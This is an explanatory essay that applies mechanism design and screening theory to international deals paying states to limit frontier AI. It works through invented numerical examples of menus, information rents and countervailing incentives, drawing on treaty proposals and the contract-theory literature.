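# Screening menus and adverse selection in paying states to forgo frontier AI

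## Why is it hard to price a state's promise not to build frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which take the largest concentrations of specialised chips to train. Several groups of researchers fear that later generations of these systems could cause a catastrophe, and have proposed international agreements under which states would limit or stop building them. Some states would give up far more than others under such an agreement, and some would refuse to join unless they got something in return. In many proposals, the states that most want such limits therefore offer benefits to the states they want to accept them. The state or coalition that makes the offer is the buyer. When a state other than the buyer gives up some share of its frontier AI programme, that share is its restraint, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

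The right price for a state's promise depends on what its frontier AI programme is worth to it. The state has a fair idea of that value and the buyer does not, so a state with little to give up has an incentive to ask for as much as a state with a lot to give up. Economists study this kind of problem in contract theory and the closely related field of mechanism design. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda on AI agents in buildings, describes mechanism design as game theory in reverse, in which the designer chooses an outcome and then looks for rules that will lead self-interested parties with private information to it.

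### Who would pay, and with what

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else, partly with benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and with economic sanctions where benefits are too weak. In that plan, the coalition is the buyer, and the states outside it that might otherwise build frontier AI are the sellers.

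Other writers propose other inducements. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his scheme on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, with access to advanced chips as the reward. A state could import them only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agency would also share benefits and monitor compliance. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found three main inducements: a place in a joint research laboratory, a share of AI resources and technology, and trade restrictions that make it costly to stay outside. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because it would mean missing the technology's benefits, and raises the idea of the United States sharing its models with China,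 since copying a model costs almost nothing.

These proposals name benefits but do not derive the terms of a deal. Scholefield and colleagues list inducements without giving a price or quantity for any of them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, comes closest. Finke suggests that one could treat the leading nations as rational actors, assign numbers to their beliefs about AI's risks and benefits and to their chances of reaching a given capability first, and derive what each wants from a treaty. But Finke describes the considerations in words instead, "for the sake of simplicity".

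No published model appears to work out how much restraint a buyer should ask of each kind of state, and for what payment, when the buyer cannot tell the kinds apart. Existing economic theory addresses the general problem. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), for instance, derives the best contract to offer an agent when only the agent knows its own technology, though it does not mention AI treaties. The example below extends such theory to AI restraint, an application that the AI governance literature has not tested.

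As of the end of November 2026, no government appears to have paid another to forgo frontier AI. The closest thing to a negotiation is the US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was announced in September and focuses on sharing information (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The same talks covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The two governments are thus already discussing large economic concessions, but the report describes no link between these and a limit on AI.

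After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this, and that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week. Washington is withholding the chips that Belfield would offer as a reward, and is not asking China for a halt in exchange.

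Calls for a slowdown have come from elsewhere, mostly without inducements. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies urged the US government to back international efforts to pace the frontier, though the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that their letter left the mechanisms undefined. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years, enforced by producing only chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. Nautilus interviewed two of them for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, which observed that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but it does not mention compensating states.

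### Hidden facts and hidden acts

Suppose a buyer did appear. It would need to know each state's type, meaning whatever the state knows about its own programme and the buyer does not. Two types are enough to show the difficulty. A strong state has a capable programme and would lose a lot by giving it up, while a weak state would lose little. A state's reservation value, the least it would accept for restraint, equals this loss, so it is high for a strong state and low for a weak one.

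A state's reservation value depends on things that no benchmark measures, such as its unpublished work, its undeclared chips and what its leaders expect AI to do for their economy or army. The capabilities of the two leaders' current models are partly public, since public tests rank the leading models and Finke can take it as given that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But a reservation value also depends on how dangerous a government believes AI to be. Finke argues that states which believe more strongly in the danger will accept more burdensome terms, which implies that a government already frightened of AI would accept a smaller payment for restraint and would gain by looking unconcerned.

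Outsiders have to guess from indirect signs. Bessent, for example, noted that Chinese firms had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence, as they tried to build their own, and judged that China was "probably many years behind". The low orders could mean that, but they could also mean that China's own chips were coming along well. Scher and colleagues predict that in any agreement each of the two powers will assume that the other is hiding chips. Companies within one country face a similar problem. OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards.

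When the parties to a deal differ in this way, an offer can attract the wrong takers, a problem called adverse selection. If an insurer sells a health policy to everyone at the average price, the policy is a bargain only for people who know they are ill, so they sign up and the insurer loses money. Similarly, an offer to pay states an average price for AI restraint would attract those with the least to give up.

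Adverse selection arises from facts hidden before an agreement is signed, and moral hazard from acts hidden afterwards, such as a state taking the money and continuing to build in secret. Writers on AI treaties have given moral hazard far more thought. Scher and colleagues say a key aim of their agreement is to assure the parties that nobody is running a secret project, and they would let no one keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns controls built into chips, includes a simple model of the problem in which two blocs each choose between keeping an agreement and racing. The agreement is more stable when being the first to break out adds less to a bloc's chance of winning the race.

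Effective measures against moral hazard may do nothing about adverse selection. If a weak state signs at a strong state's price and keeps every promise, inspectors will find no breach in its data centres, but the buyer will still have overpaid. To keep the two problems separate, the following example assumes that every state that signs keeps its promises.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. One state in three is weak and the rest are strong. The buyer knows these proportions but cannot tell which state is which. Giving up a share q of its programme costs a weak state 20q and a strong state 60q, so the reservation value for full restraint is 20 for a weak state and 60 for a strong one.

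Giving up a share q of a programme is worth 100q − 40q² to the buyer. Each further slice is worth less, from 9.6 for the first tenth to 2.4 for the last, as one would expect if states gave up their most dangerous work first. The proposals also allow for partial restraint, since a cap on computing power can be set high or low. The caps that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and Finke envisions an agreement that raises its cap in steps.

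A buyer who can see each state's type would pay each state exactly its reservation value and choose the amount of restraint that leaves the most over. From a weak state it gains 100q − 40q² − 20q, or 80q − 40q², which rises until q reaches 1. It therefore buys the whole programme for 20, receives 60 of value and keeps 40. From a strong state it gains 40q − 40q², which is highest at q = ½, because further restraint costs the strong state more than it is worth to the buyer. The buyer therefore pays 30 for half the programme, receives 40 of value and keeps 10. With one weak state for every two strong ones, the average gain is (40 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3, or 20 per state.

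A buyer that can't tell strong states from weak ones, and can make only one offer to all of them, might offer 46.7, the average cost of full restraint. Strong states refuse because restraint would cost them 60, while weak states accept because it would cost them only 20. The buyer gets 60 of value for 46.7, but only from the one state in three that is weak, so it gains an average of 4.4 per state. It also pays the weak states more than twice what they would have accepted. If it raises the offer to 60, every state signs, but the buyer gains nothing.

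Two single offers do better, and each is the best of its kind. The buyer can give up on the strong states and offer 20 for full restraint. Only weak states sign, at a gain of 40 apiece, and the average is 13.3. Or it can offer terms that both types accept. It must then pay the strong state's cost of 60q to everybody, which leaves it 40q − 40q² from each state. That again peaks at half restraint, for a payment of 30 and a gain of 10. (At exactly its reservation value a state is indifferent, and the example lets it sign.)

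| What the buyer does | Who signs | Gain from a weak state | Gain from a strong state | Average gain | Average restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each type and pays its reservation value | Both | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Offers 20 for full restraint | Weak only | 40 | 0 | 13.3 | 0.33 |
| Offers 30 for half restraint | Both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

The offer of 20 earns the buyer more than the offer of 30, but it leaves every strong programme running and buys less restraint overall. The offer of 20 earns 40 times the share of weak states, while the offer of 30 earns 10 whatever the mix of states. If fewer than one state in four were weak, the buyer would do better to offer 30 for half.

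The lead also depends on the favourable assumption that a given share of restraint is worth the same to the buyer whichever state provides it. A buyer afraid of the most capable systems would presumably value a strong state's restraint more, which would make an offer that only weak states accept look much worse. The example also ignores that one state's programme may be worth more, or less, once its rivals have stopped.

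Either way, the buyer loses something because it doesn't know which states are weak. If it offers 20, it misses deals with strong states that would have benefited both sides. If it offers 30, it pays a weak state 30 to give up half of its programme, which costs that state only 10, when it could have stopped the whole programme for 20. Offering both of the deals it would make with full information, and asking each state to take the one meant for it, would not solve the problem. A weak state gains nothing by accepting 20 for its whole programme but gains 20 by accepting 30 for half of it. All the weak states would therefore claim to be strong, and the buyer's average gain would fall back to 10.

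A better arrangement would have to earn the buyer more than 13.3, and the most it could earn is 20. The buyer, still unable to tell strong states from weak ones, would have to get some restraint from strong states without offering terms that weak states prefer to their own.

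## How can a menu of offers make states reveal their type?

The buyer can make states reveal their type by publishing two offers and letting each state choose one. In the invented example, the best pair is 30 for full restraint and 15 for a quarter of full restraint. Economists call such a set of offers a menu, and they use the term screening for designing the menu so that each type prefers a different offer.

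A weak state that accepts 30 for its whole programme gives up something worth 20 to it and gains 10. If it posed as strong and accepted 15 for a quarter of its programme, it would give up 5 and also gain 10. The example assumes that a state indifferent between two offers takes the one meant for it, though adding a small sum to the 30 would make the weak state prefer its own offer. A strong state that accepts 15 for a quarter of its programme just covers its loss of 15, while accepting 30 for the whole programme would leave it 30 short. Each type therefore picks its own offer, and the buyer, who couldn't tell the states apart beforehand, can identify each state's type from the offer it signed.

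The buyer receives 60 of value from a weak state and keeps 30 after payment. From a strong state it receives 22.5 and keeps 7.5. With two strong states for every weak one, the buyer keeps an average of 15 per state. It would keep 13.3 or 10 with the two single offers, and 20 if it knew every state's type.

Information rent accounts for 3.3 of the missing 5. Because the buyer can't tell a state's type, each weak state gets 10 more than its reservation value, which comes to an average of 3.3 over all states. Nobody receives the other 1.7, which is lost because strong states give up only a quarter under the menu. The efficient amount for them, which a fully informed buyer would choose, is a half.

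The menu achieves the same average restraint as the single offer of 30 for half a programme, but costs 20 per state instead of 30. Under the menu, however, weak programmes stop completely, while three-quarters of every strong programme continues.

### Four constraints, two of which bind

Finding the best menu is a standard textbook problem. In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) work through it for a buyer who cannot observe a supplier's costs. Their low-cost supplier corresponds to the weak state, which gives up little by forgoing frontier AI.

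Let the offer for weak states be a share w for a payment W, and the offer for strong states a share s for a payment S. The buyer wants to make its average gain as large as possible:

⅓(100w − 40w² − W) + ⅔(100s − 40s² − S)

Four conditions limit what it can offer.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Weak states do at least as well by signing as by refusing (participation) | W − 20w ≥ 0 |
| Strong states do at least as well by signing as by refusing (participation) | S − 60s ≥ 0 |
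| Weak states gain nothing by taking the strong states' offer (incentive compatibility) | W − 20w ≥ S − 20s |
| Strong states gain nothing by taking the weak states' offer (incentive compatibility) | S − 60s ≥ W − 60w |

A constraint binds when the buyer's best menu only just satisfies it. The constraint that weak states be willing to participate does not bind. A weak state can always take the offer meant for strong states, and it loses less from restraint, so any terms a strong state would accept leave a weak state better off than if it refused. Strong states also seem unlikely to pose as weak, because they would have to give up more of a programme that they value more. Laffont and Martimort therefore set aside the constraint against this and check at the end that the solution satisfies it.

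The two remaining constraints are that strong states must be willing to participate and that weak states must not gain by bluffing. Both must bind. If strong states gained from their offer, the buyer could cut both payments by the same small amount without changing anybody's choice. If weak states strictly preferred their own offer, the buyer could cut W alone. So S = 60s, and W = 20w + 40s. The 40s term is the information rent, which is the difference between the two types' costs multiplied by the share the buyer asks of *strong* states.

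With these payments put in, the average gain becomes

⅓(80w − 40w² − 40s) + ⅔(40s − 40s²)

The weak states' share w appears only in 80w − 40w², which is largest at w = 1, so the buyer asks weak states for the efficient amount. The terms in s add up to (40s − 80s²)/3, which is largest at s = ¼. The payments are then S = 15 and W = 20 + 10 = 30. The condition set aside earlier holds because a strong state would lose 30 by taking the weak states' offer.

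Adding the two incentive constraints together gives another result, w ≥ s. As Laffont and Martimort point out, this follows from the constraints alone, whatever the buyer wants. This is a problem for AI restraint, because a buyer that fears weak programmes less might want to stop strong ones entirely and leave weak ones alone. It can't do so with payments and restraint alone, because any payment that persuades a strong state to give up a larger share will appeal even more to a weak one. The closest it can get is to ask both for the same restraint.

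### Why the buyer cuts the strong states' offer

Suppose the buyer required efficient restraint from every state. It would pay strong states 30 for half restraint. It would then have to pay weak states 40 for full restraint, because they could get 20 more than their cost by posing as strong. The buyer's average gain would be 13.3, the same as if it ignored strong states and offered 20 for full restraint.

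If the buyer now cuts the strong states' share from 0.5 to 0.4, it gives up 0.4 of gain on each strong state, because the last slice before the efficient point was barely worth buying. But the cut makes posing as strong less attractive, so the buyer can pay each weak state 4 less. For every three states, two strong and one weak, it loses 0.8 and saves 4. The next cut, to 0.3, loses 2.4 and again saves 4. Because the losses grow with each cut while the saving stays the same, the buyer does best at a share of 0.25, where the loss from a small further cut equals the saving.

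| Offer to strong states | Offer to weak states, for full restraint | Gain from a strong state | Gain from a weak state | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 40 | 13.3 |
| 6 for 0.1 | 24 | 3.6 | 36 | 14.4 |
| 15 for 0.25 | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 15 |
| 24 for 0.4 | 36 | 9.6 | 24 | 14.4 |
| 30 for 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 13.3 |

Mussa and Rosen (1978) worked out the same logic for a monopolist that sells a product in several qualities and cannot see how much each customer cares about quality. If the seller makes the cheap version slightly worse than the efficient quality, it loses almost nothing on the people who buy that version, and it can charge everyone else more for the good version because the alternative is less appealing. Mussa and Rosen point out that serving the less keen customers reduces what the seller can earn from the keen ones.

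Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, found the same for quantities, and noted that the best scheme in this family of problems is typically efficient at only one point. For a seller, that point is the customer who values the good most, but for a buyer of restraint it is the state with the least to give up. The buyer therefore buys too little restraint from the states whose programmes it presumably cares about most.

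### When strong states get no offer at all

How far to cut depends on the mix of states. If ν is the share of states that are weak, Laffont and Martimort's condition for the strong states' offer becomes, with the example's numbers,

100 − 80s = 60 + 40 × ν/(1 − ν)

The left side is the value to the buyer of a little more restraint from a strong state. The right side is the cost of that restraint, which is 60 for the restraint itself plus the extra rent to weak states. The rent matters more when there are more weak states for each strong one. If one state in ten is weak, the buyer should ask strong states to forgo 0.44 of their programmes, close to the efficient half. If one in three is weak, it should ask for 0.25, and if four in ten are weak, only 0.17.

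When half the states are weak, the right-hand side reaches 100, the value of the first and most valuable slice of restraint. At that share or higher, the buyer should offer strong states nothing. The menu then contains only one offer, 20 for full restraint. Weak states lose their rent, and strong states continue their programmes without restraint.

The cut-off at one half comes from the invented numbers, and whether the buyer drops the high-cost type also depends on the shape of the buyer's value function. Laffont and Martimort show that the buyer never drops the high-cost type if the marginal value of what that type supplies is infinite at zero. A government convinced that even a small cut in the strongest programme would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe might be near that case, and would accept paying weak states their rent. But Laffont and Martimort also show that if each deal carries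 a fixed cost, the buyer again drops the high-cost type when low-cost types are common enough. Letting foreign inspectors in at all could be such a cost, since a state bears it however little restraint it sells.

### More than two types

Real states don't come in two kinds. Let θ be what full restraint would cost a state, let F(θ) be the share of states whose cost is θ or less, and let f(θ) be the density, meaning how thickly states cluster around θ. If V′(q) is the value to the buyer of a little more restraint, the rule for the best menu is

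V′(q) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

The buyer should buy restraint from a state until the last unit is worth that state's cost of providing it plus a rent term. A slightly larger offer to states with costs near θ brings a gain on those states, in proportion to their density f(θ). It also makes their offer more tempting to every state with lower costs, so the buyer has to raise its payments to all of those states, which make up a share F(θ) of the total. The rent term is therefore F(θ)/f(θ). For the state with the lowest cost, F is 0, so the buyer purchases as much restraint as it would if it knew that state's cost. Laffont and Martimort call the sum of the state's cost and the rent term a "virtual" cost, because the buyer should behave as though restraint cost that much.

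Economists also use this reasoning outside shops. In Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), a regulator sets a firm's price and subsidy as functions of the cost the firm reports. Mussa and Rosen's seller uses the mirror image of the buyer's rule, valuing each customer at θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), which is the customer's taste for quality minus a term for the rent left to customers with stronger tastes.

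Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 20 and 60 (these figures are invented too). Then F/f is θ − 20, and the rule gives q = (60 − θ)/40. A state with a cost of 20 gives up everything. A state with a cost of 40 gives up half, though three-quarters would be efficient, and one with a cost of 60 gives up nothing, though half would be efficient. The buyer can publish the whole menu as a single price list that pays 60q − 20q² for a share q, which comes to 13.75 for a quarter, 25 for a half and 40 for everything. Each state sells restraint until the next slice pays less than it costs, so the buyer doesn't have to ask any state for its type. The price per unit falls as the amount rises, like the quantity discounts that Maskin and Riley derived for a monopolist's customers.

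The rule works only if it requires less of states with higher costs, and it may not do so when the distribution of costs is lumpy. In Mussa and Rosen's model, the seller deals with this by giving a band of neighbouring types the same product, which pools types over part of the range. This could easily matter for AI, where a couple of very large programmes stand well apart from many small ones.

### Could a cleverer procedure do better?

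A government would be unlikely to just publish a price list. It might negotiate over several rounds, circulate questionnaires, hold an auction or let states make counter-offers. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the set of games a designer could choose from as enormous and complex, so it is surprising that anyone can identify the best one.

The revelation principle holds that whatever a buyer can achieve with any procedure, however elaborate, it can also achieve with a menu that has at most one offer per type and gives every state reason to choose honestly. Laffont and Martimort prove it in a few lines. Under any procedure, each type has a best strategy, which may involve bluffing, and that strategy leads to some amount of restraint and some payment. The buyer can offer those outcomes directly as a menu. If a weak state preferred the strong state's outcome on this menu, it would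 already have copied the strong state's strategy in the original procedure and got that outcome there. So each type picks the outcome it would have reached anyway, and the buyer gets the same result.

In the previous section's failed pair of offers, for example, the buyer offers 20 for full restraint and 30 for half, and weak states lie and take the 30. A single offer of 30 for half restraint would have the same result without any state needing to lie. Any scheme that involves lying can likewise be replaced by an honest one with the same result, so the buyer can never gain from states' lies. Because an honest menu can earn the buyer at most 15 in the example, no auction, questionnaire or round of talks can earn more from the same states.

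According to Laffont and Martimort, Gibbard proved a version of the revelation principle for voting rules in 1973, several others generalised it over the following years, and Baron and Myerson were the first to use the name.

The ceiling of 15 holds only if the buyer learns about states solely from their choices, so it doesn't apply when the buyer has independent evidence about a programme. The ceiling also depends on treating "one in three" as the chance that any given state is weak. If the buyer instead knew that exactly one of three particular states was weak, and all three claimed to be strong, it would know that one of them was lying. Maskin and Riley mention the same qualification for a seller and think such exact knowledge improbable in practice, though it is a bit less improbable when there are only a handful of AI powers.

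### How much a very simple menu captures

A continuous price list for AI restraint would be hard to negotiate and harder to explain to a parliament. Governments have the same difficulty in procurement, and Rogerson (2003), in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, asked how much a buyer loses by offering a simple menu instead.

In Rogerson's model, a supplier knows its own underlying cost and can reduce it through effort, but the buyer sees only the final bill. The ideal solution is a range of contracts that share costs in different proportions. Rogerson replaced it with two: a fixed price, under which the supplier keeps whatever it saves, and full reimbursement of costs. Low-cost suppliers choose the fixed price and high-cost ones choose reimbursement. The pair gives the buyer at least three-quarters of the gain that the ideal menu offers over reimbursement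 alone. This assumes that every underlying cost in the range is equally likely and that the burden of effort rises with the square of the saving.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, tried other distributions. When low costs were more likely, Rogerson's pair captured more than three-quarters, and often more than nine-tenths. When high costs were more likely and the range was wide, it captured less than a fifth in one case and under 1 per cent in the most extreme case they tabulated. Replacing the fixed price with a contract that shares costs in one fixed proportion always secured more than 73 per cent across the family of distributions they studied.

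Most states have little frontier AI to give up, which resembles the favourable case, but a buyer who deals only with the leading powers may face the unfavourable one. In either case, the three-quarters figure is not a forecast for AI restraint, because Rogerson's buyer sees the supplier's actual costs afterwards, while nobody can audit what a country would have earned from a model it didn't train.

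In the invented example where costs are spread evenly between 20 and 60, the best single offer is about 31 for two-thirds of a programme. It earns the buyer 11.9 per state, eight-ninths of the 13.3 that the full price list earns. In the invented example with two types, the best single offer also earns eight-ninths of the menu's gain (13.3 out of 15). It does worst relative to the menu when one state in four is weak, earning 10 against 13.3. So a single well-chosen offer captures most of the buyer's gain. But with evenly spread costs, the third of states with the most to lose refuse it, while nearly all of them would sell at least a little restraint under the price list. If the buyer cares mainly about strong programmes, their participation is a better argument for a menu than the extra money.

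### What the model takes for granted

The buyer has to know how common each type is and what restraint costs it. Some mistakes lose the buyer little. If it builds its menu for one weak state in three and only one in ten is weak, it earns 9.75 per state, slightly less than the 10 it would have earned by offering every state 30 for half restraint. Mistakes about costs lose more, because the best menu only just covers strong states' costs and leaves weak states indifferent between the two offers. If full restraint really costs strong states 65, they all refuse. If it costs weak states 25, they all take the 15 for a quarter restraint, and the buyer's average gain falls by half, to 7.5. Raising the weak states' payment from 30 to 34 would guard against that error, but if their cost turns out to be 20 after all, the menu earns 13.7, hardly more than the single offer of 20.

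Some economists have dropped the assumption of known odds. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, showed that Rogerson's pair of contracts minimises the worst-case expected payment when the buyer doesn't know how hard the supplier finds it to cut costs. Guo and Shmaya (2025) looked for a policy that would let Baron and Myerson's regulator do "fairly well" in all circumstances without assigning them probabilities. This approach seems more suitable than the textbook one for a buyer of AI restraint, who has no past deals to estimate from.

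The model gives the buyer the right to make a final offer, which a strong state may not grant. It also requires the buyer to stand by the menu after states have chosen, even though both sides could gain from a further deal. A strong state that has sold a quarter of its programme would sell another quarter for 15, and the buyer would value it at 17.5.

A menu needs restraint that somebody can check. Laffont and Martimort assume that a court can observe both the quantity and the payment and punish anyone who departs from the contract, but states have no such court. If restraint is defined as a share of a programme, a state could also overstate the programme's size and "give up" a quarter that never existed. Procurement theory has a partial parallel. In *Contracting with Private Knowledge of Production Capacity*, Chu and Sappington (2010) consider suppliers who hide their capacity as well as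 their costs, and find that these suppliers have no incentive to exaggerate their capacity under Rogerson's two contracts. An absolute cap on computing power, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would at least avoid the need to agree on a baseline.

A menu may even be a mistake if the buyer can't see what states do after signing. *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2021) studies risk-neutral agents with limited liability who hide both their type and their effort. Under a further technical condition, the principal does best by offering everyone the same contract. According to the version published in 2022, this is because an agent choosing among several contracts will, for any given level of effort, pick the one that pays it most, which also costs the principal most. The condition holds whenever there are only two possible outcomes, as there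 might be under a treaty whose inspectors could report only whether they had found a breach.

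## Who collects the information rent, the weak state or the strong one?

In the two-type example, weak states collect the information rent, because any state can claim to value its programme highly but only weak states gain by lying about it. Which lies are worth telling depends on the terms of the deal. If the buyer pays states for their AI chips and each state must hand over every chip it declares, a state with few chips can't pretend to have many, because it would have to produce them, but a state with many can declare only a few and keep the rest.

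### A strong state with chips to hide

These figures are again invented, with losses and payments in billions of dollars a year. A weak state owns 20 units of computing power and would lose 20 by giving them all up. A strong state owns 100 units and would lose 60 by giving them all up, but only 12 by giving up 20 units, because it could keep using the other 80. A buyer that could count every state's chips would pay each weak state 20 and each strong state 60, and would get all their computing power.

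A buyer that relies on declarations can't get everything at those prices, because a strong state could declare 20 units, hide 80 and take the weak state's payment of 20. That would leave it 8 ahead, whereas declaring everything for 60 would leave it no better off. The buyer must therefore pay the strong state 68 for a full declaration. The weak state gets only its reservation value of 20, and the strong state collects a rent of 8.

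In both examples, the rent goes to the type that loses less by delivering what the other type's offer requires. A weak state loses 5 by giving up a quarter of its programme and a strong state loses 15, so weak states collect the rent when the buyer pays for shares. A weak state loses 20 by giving up twenty units of computing power and a strong state loses 12, so strong states collect the rent when the buyer pays for chips.

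To make bluffing less attractive, the buyer would now cut its offer to weak states, rather than its offer to strong states as in the last section. Suppose a unit is worth 1.5 to the buyer whoever owned it. Buying a unit from a weak state for 1 then earns the buyer 0.5, but it adds 0.4 to what each strong state could gain by hiding chips. With two strong states for every weak one, that costs the buyer more than it earns. The buyer does better to ignore weak states and offer 60 for 100 units, which earns it an average of 60 per state, against 58 if it buys from everybody. It should buy from weak states only when more than four states in nine are weak.

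Here, unlike in the last section, strong programmes can stop while weak ones go on, because a weak state can't take an offer that requires 100 units. A state might get around this by borrowing an ally's chips for the count, but that seems harder than hiding its own.

### Agents who can conceal but not invent

*Screening for Choice Sets* studies agents in the strong state's position. An agent privately knows which technologies it can use and reports them to the party that sets the terms. It can conceal a technology but can't report one it lacks, because the other party can check. The paper also assumes that the agents' sets of technologies are nested, so a more capable agent has every technology a less capable one has, plus others.

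Under these assumptions, incentive compatibility requires only that the payoff promised to the agent never fall as the agent reports more capability. The party setting the terms can do what it would do with full knowledge wherever that leaves more capable agents at least as well off as less capable ones. Where that would leave more capable agents worse off, they would hide some of their capability, so the best terms give a whole band of agents the same payoff, however much each one reports.

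One of the paper's applications concerns a politician who depends on civil servants to learn which reforms are feasible. The servants dislike change, and the more capable ones know how to carry out more radical reforms. If the politician often misjudges which direction reform should take, using everything the servants know would hurt the most capable ones most. The politician then has to promise all of them the same payoff and forgo some of the reforms they reveal. A strong state that expects a harsher deal the more it declares is in much the same position as the capable civil servants.

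The form of these terms does not depend on how common each type is. For any terms of a different form, some terms of this form do at least as well whatever the mix of agents, and sometimes better. This is useful for a buyer of AI restraint, which has little idea how many states are hiding something. The paper also finds that when the party setting the terms has more options that don't depend on the agent's report, that party does better, but the agent does not necessarily do better.

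However, flat rewards are enough in this model only because a concealed technology earns the agent nothing, so an agent that reports less than it has gets exactly the payoff of a less capable agent. In the invented case, by contrast, the strong state's 80 hidden units keep running and are still worth 48 to it. If they had to stand idle, the state would give up 60 to receive a payment of 20, and the buyer could get everything for 60. Even if the hidden chips keep running, the state's gain of 8 disappears if secrecy reduces their value by a sixth, from 48 to 40. The strong state's rent therefore depends on how well it can use the chips it hides, as well as on whether it can hide them.

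### When both lies tempt at once

An agreement that pays states both to cap their training runs and to limit their unmonitored chips could easily reward a state for exaggerating what its programme is worth or for understating how large it is. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, any state can promise to respect the cap, including one that could never have afforded a run that large. The chip limit gives a state with many chips a reason to declare few.

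Economists call this situation countervailing incentives, a term that Laffont and Martimort credit to Sappington and Lewis's *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (1989). That paper uses Baron and Myerson's model of a regulated firm, but assumes that firms with low running costs have high fixed costs. A firm can overstate its running cost to get a higher price for each unit, or understate it to claim more for its fixed cost. Which is more profitable depends on the firm's true costs.

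Something similar could happen with AI if a rival power offered cheap access to its models to states that stayed out of the agreement, and gave the most help to those with the weakest programmes. A state that signed would lose this help however little restraint it sold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cost of full restraint is spread evenly between 20 and 60, as in the price-list example. A state with a cost of 20 also loses help worth 30 by signing, and this loss falls steadily to zero as the cost rises to 60.

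With these figures, giving up three-quarters of a programme costs every state exactly 45 in total. If the buyer asks for more than three-quarters, states with high costs lose most, so it pays to claim a high cost. If the buyer asks for less, the rival's help matters more, and it pays to claim a low one. The best menu looks like this:

| Cost of full restraint | Loss from signing at all | Efficient share | Share the buyer asks for | Payment | Rent |
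|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 51.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 26.25 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 48.44 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 45 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 45 | 0 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 45 | 0 |
| 55 | 3.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 38.44 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 31.25 | 1.25 |

States with the lowest and highest costs collect rent, and those in the middle collect none. Half of all states, those with costs between 30 and 50, accept the same payment of 45 to forgo three-quarters of their frontier AI, so the buyer learns little about them from their choice. The buyer asks too little of states just below this band, which makes it less profitable for low-cost states to overstate their costs, and too much of states just above it, which makes it less profitable for high-cost states to understate theirs.

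Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, give a test for when this happens. They check whether the two temptations cancel out for some type in the middle at the amount a fully informed buyer would ask of it. In the example, they cancel out for the state with a cost of 40, which a fully informed buyer would ask for exactly three-quarters.

The terms for middle states depend on how the second loss varies with the first. Sappington and Lewis found that a band of middle types takes the same terms, and that only a single type within the band earns nothing. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *On Countervailing Incentives*, traced the shared terms to an assumption about curvature. For AI, their result means that middle states may share an offer if the rival's help falls slowly at first and then steeply as programmes get stronger. If it falls steeply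 at first and then levels off, the buyer can make each state a different offer, although some middle states still earn no rent. In the example, the help falls steadily, which is the borderline case and produces both a shared offer and a band of states without rent.

Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, showed that the best contract may leave out middle types altogether. A small change to the example produces this result. If signing cost every state a further 8, the buyer would lose money on any deal with a state whose cost lay between about 31 and 49, but would still gain from deals with states whose costs were lower or higher. The excluded states would have respectable programmes of their own and moderate help from the rival, which seems to describe several middle powers.

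Outside options can also decide who leaves first when a government pays people to stop working. In a model by Jeon and Laffont (1999), described in Laffont and Martimort's textbook, a government buys out workers from an overstaffed public firm without knowing how productive each one is. If the productive workers have good enough prospects in the private sector, they leave first. In the cases the textbook works through, fewer workers leave than would if the government knew each worker's productivity. Most governments would regret losing their best staff first, but that order would suit a buyer of AI restraint, who would want the ablest programmes to stop first.

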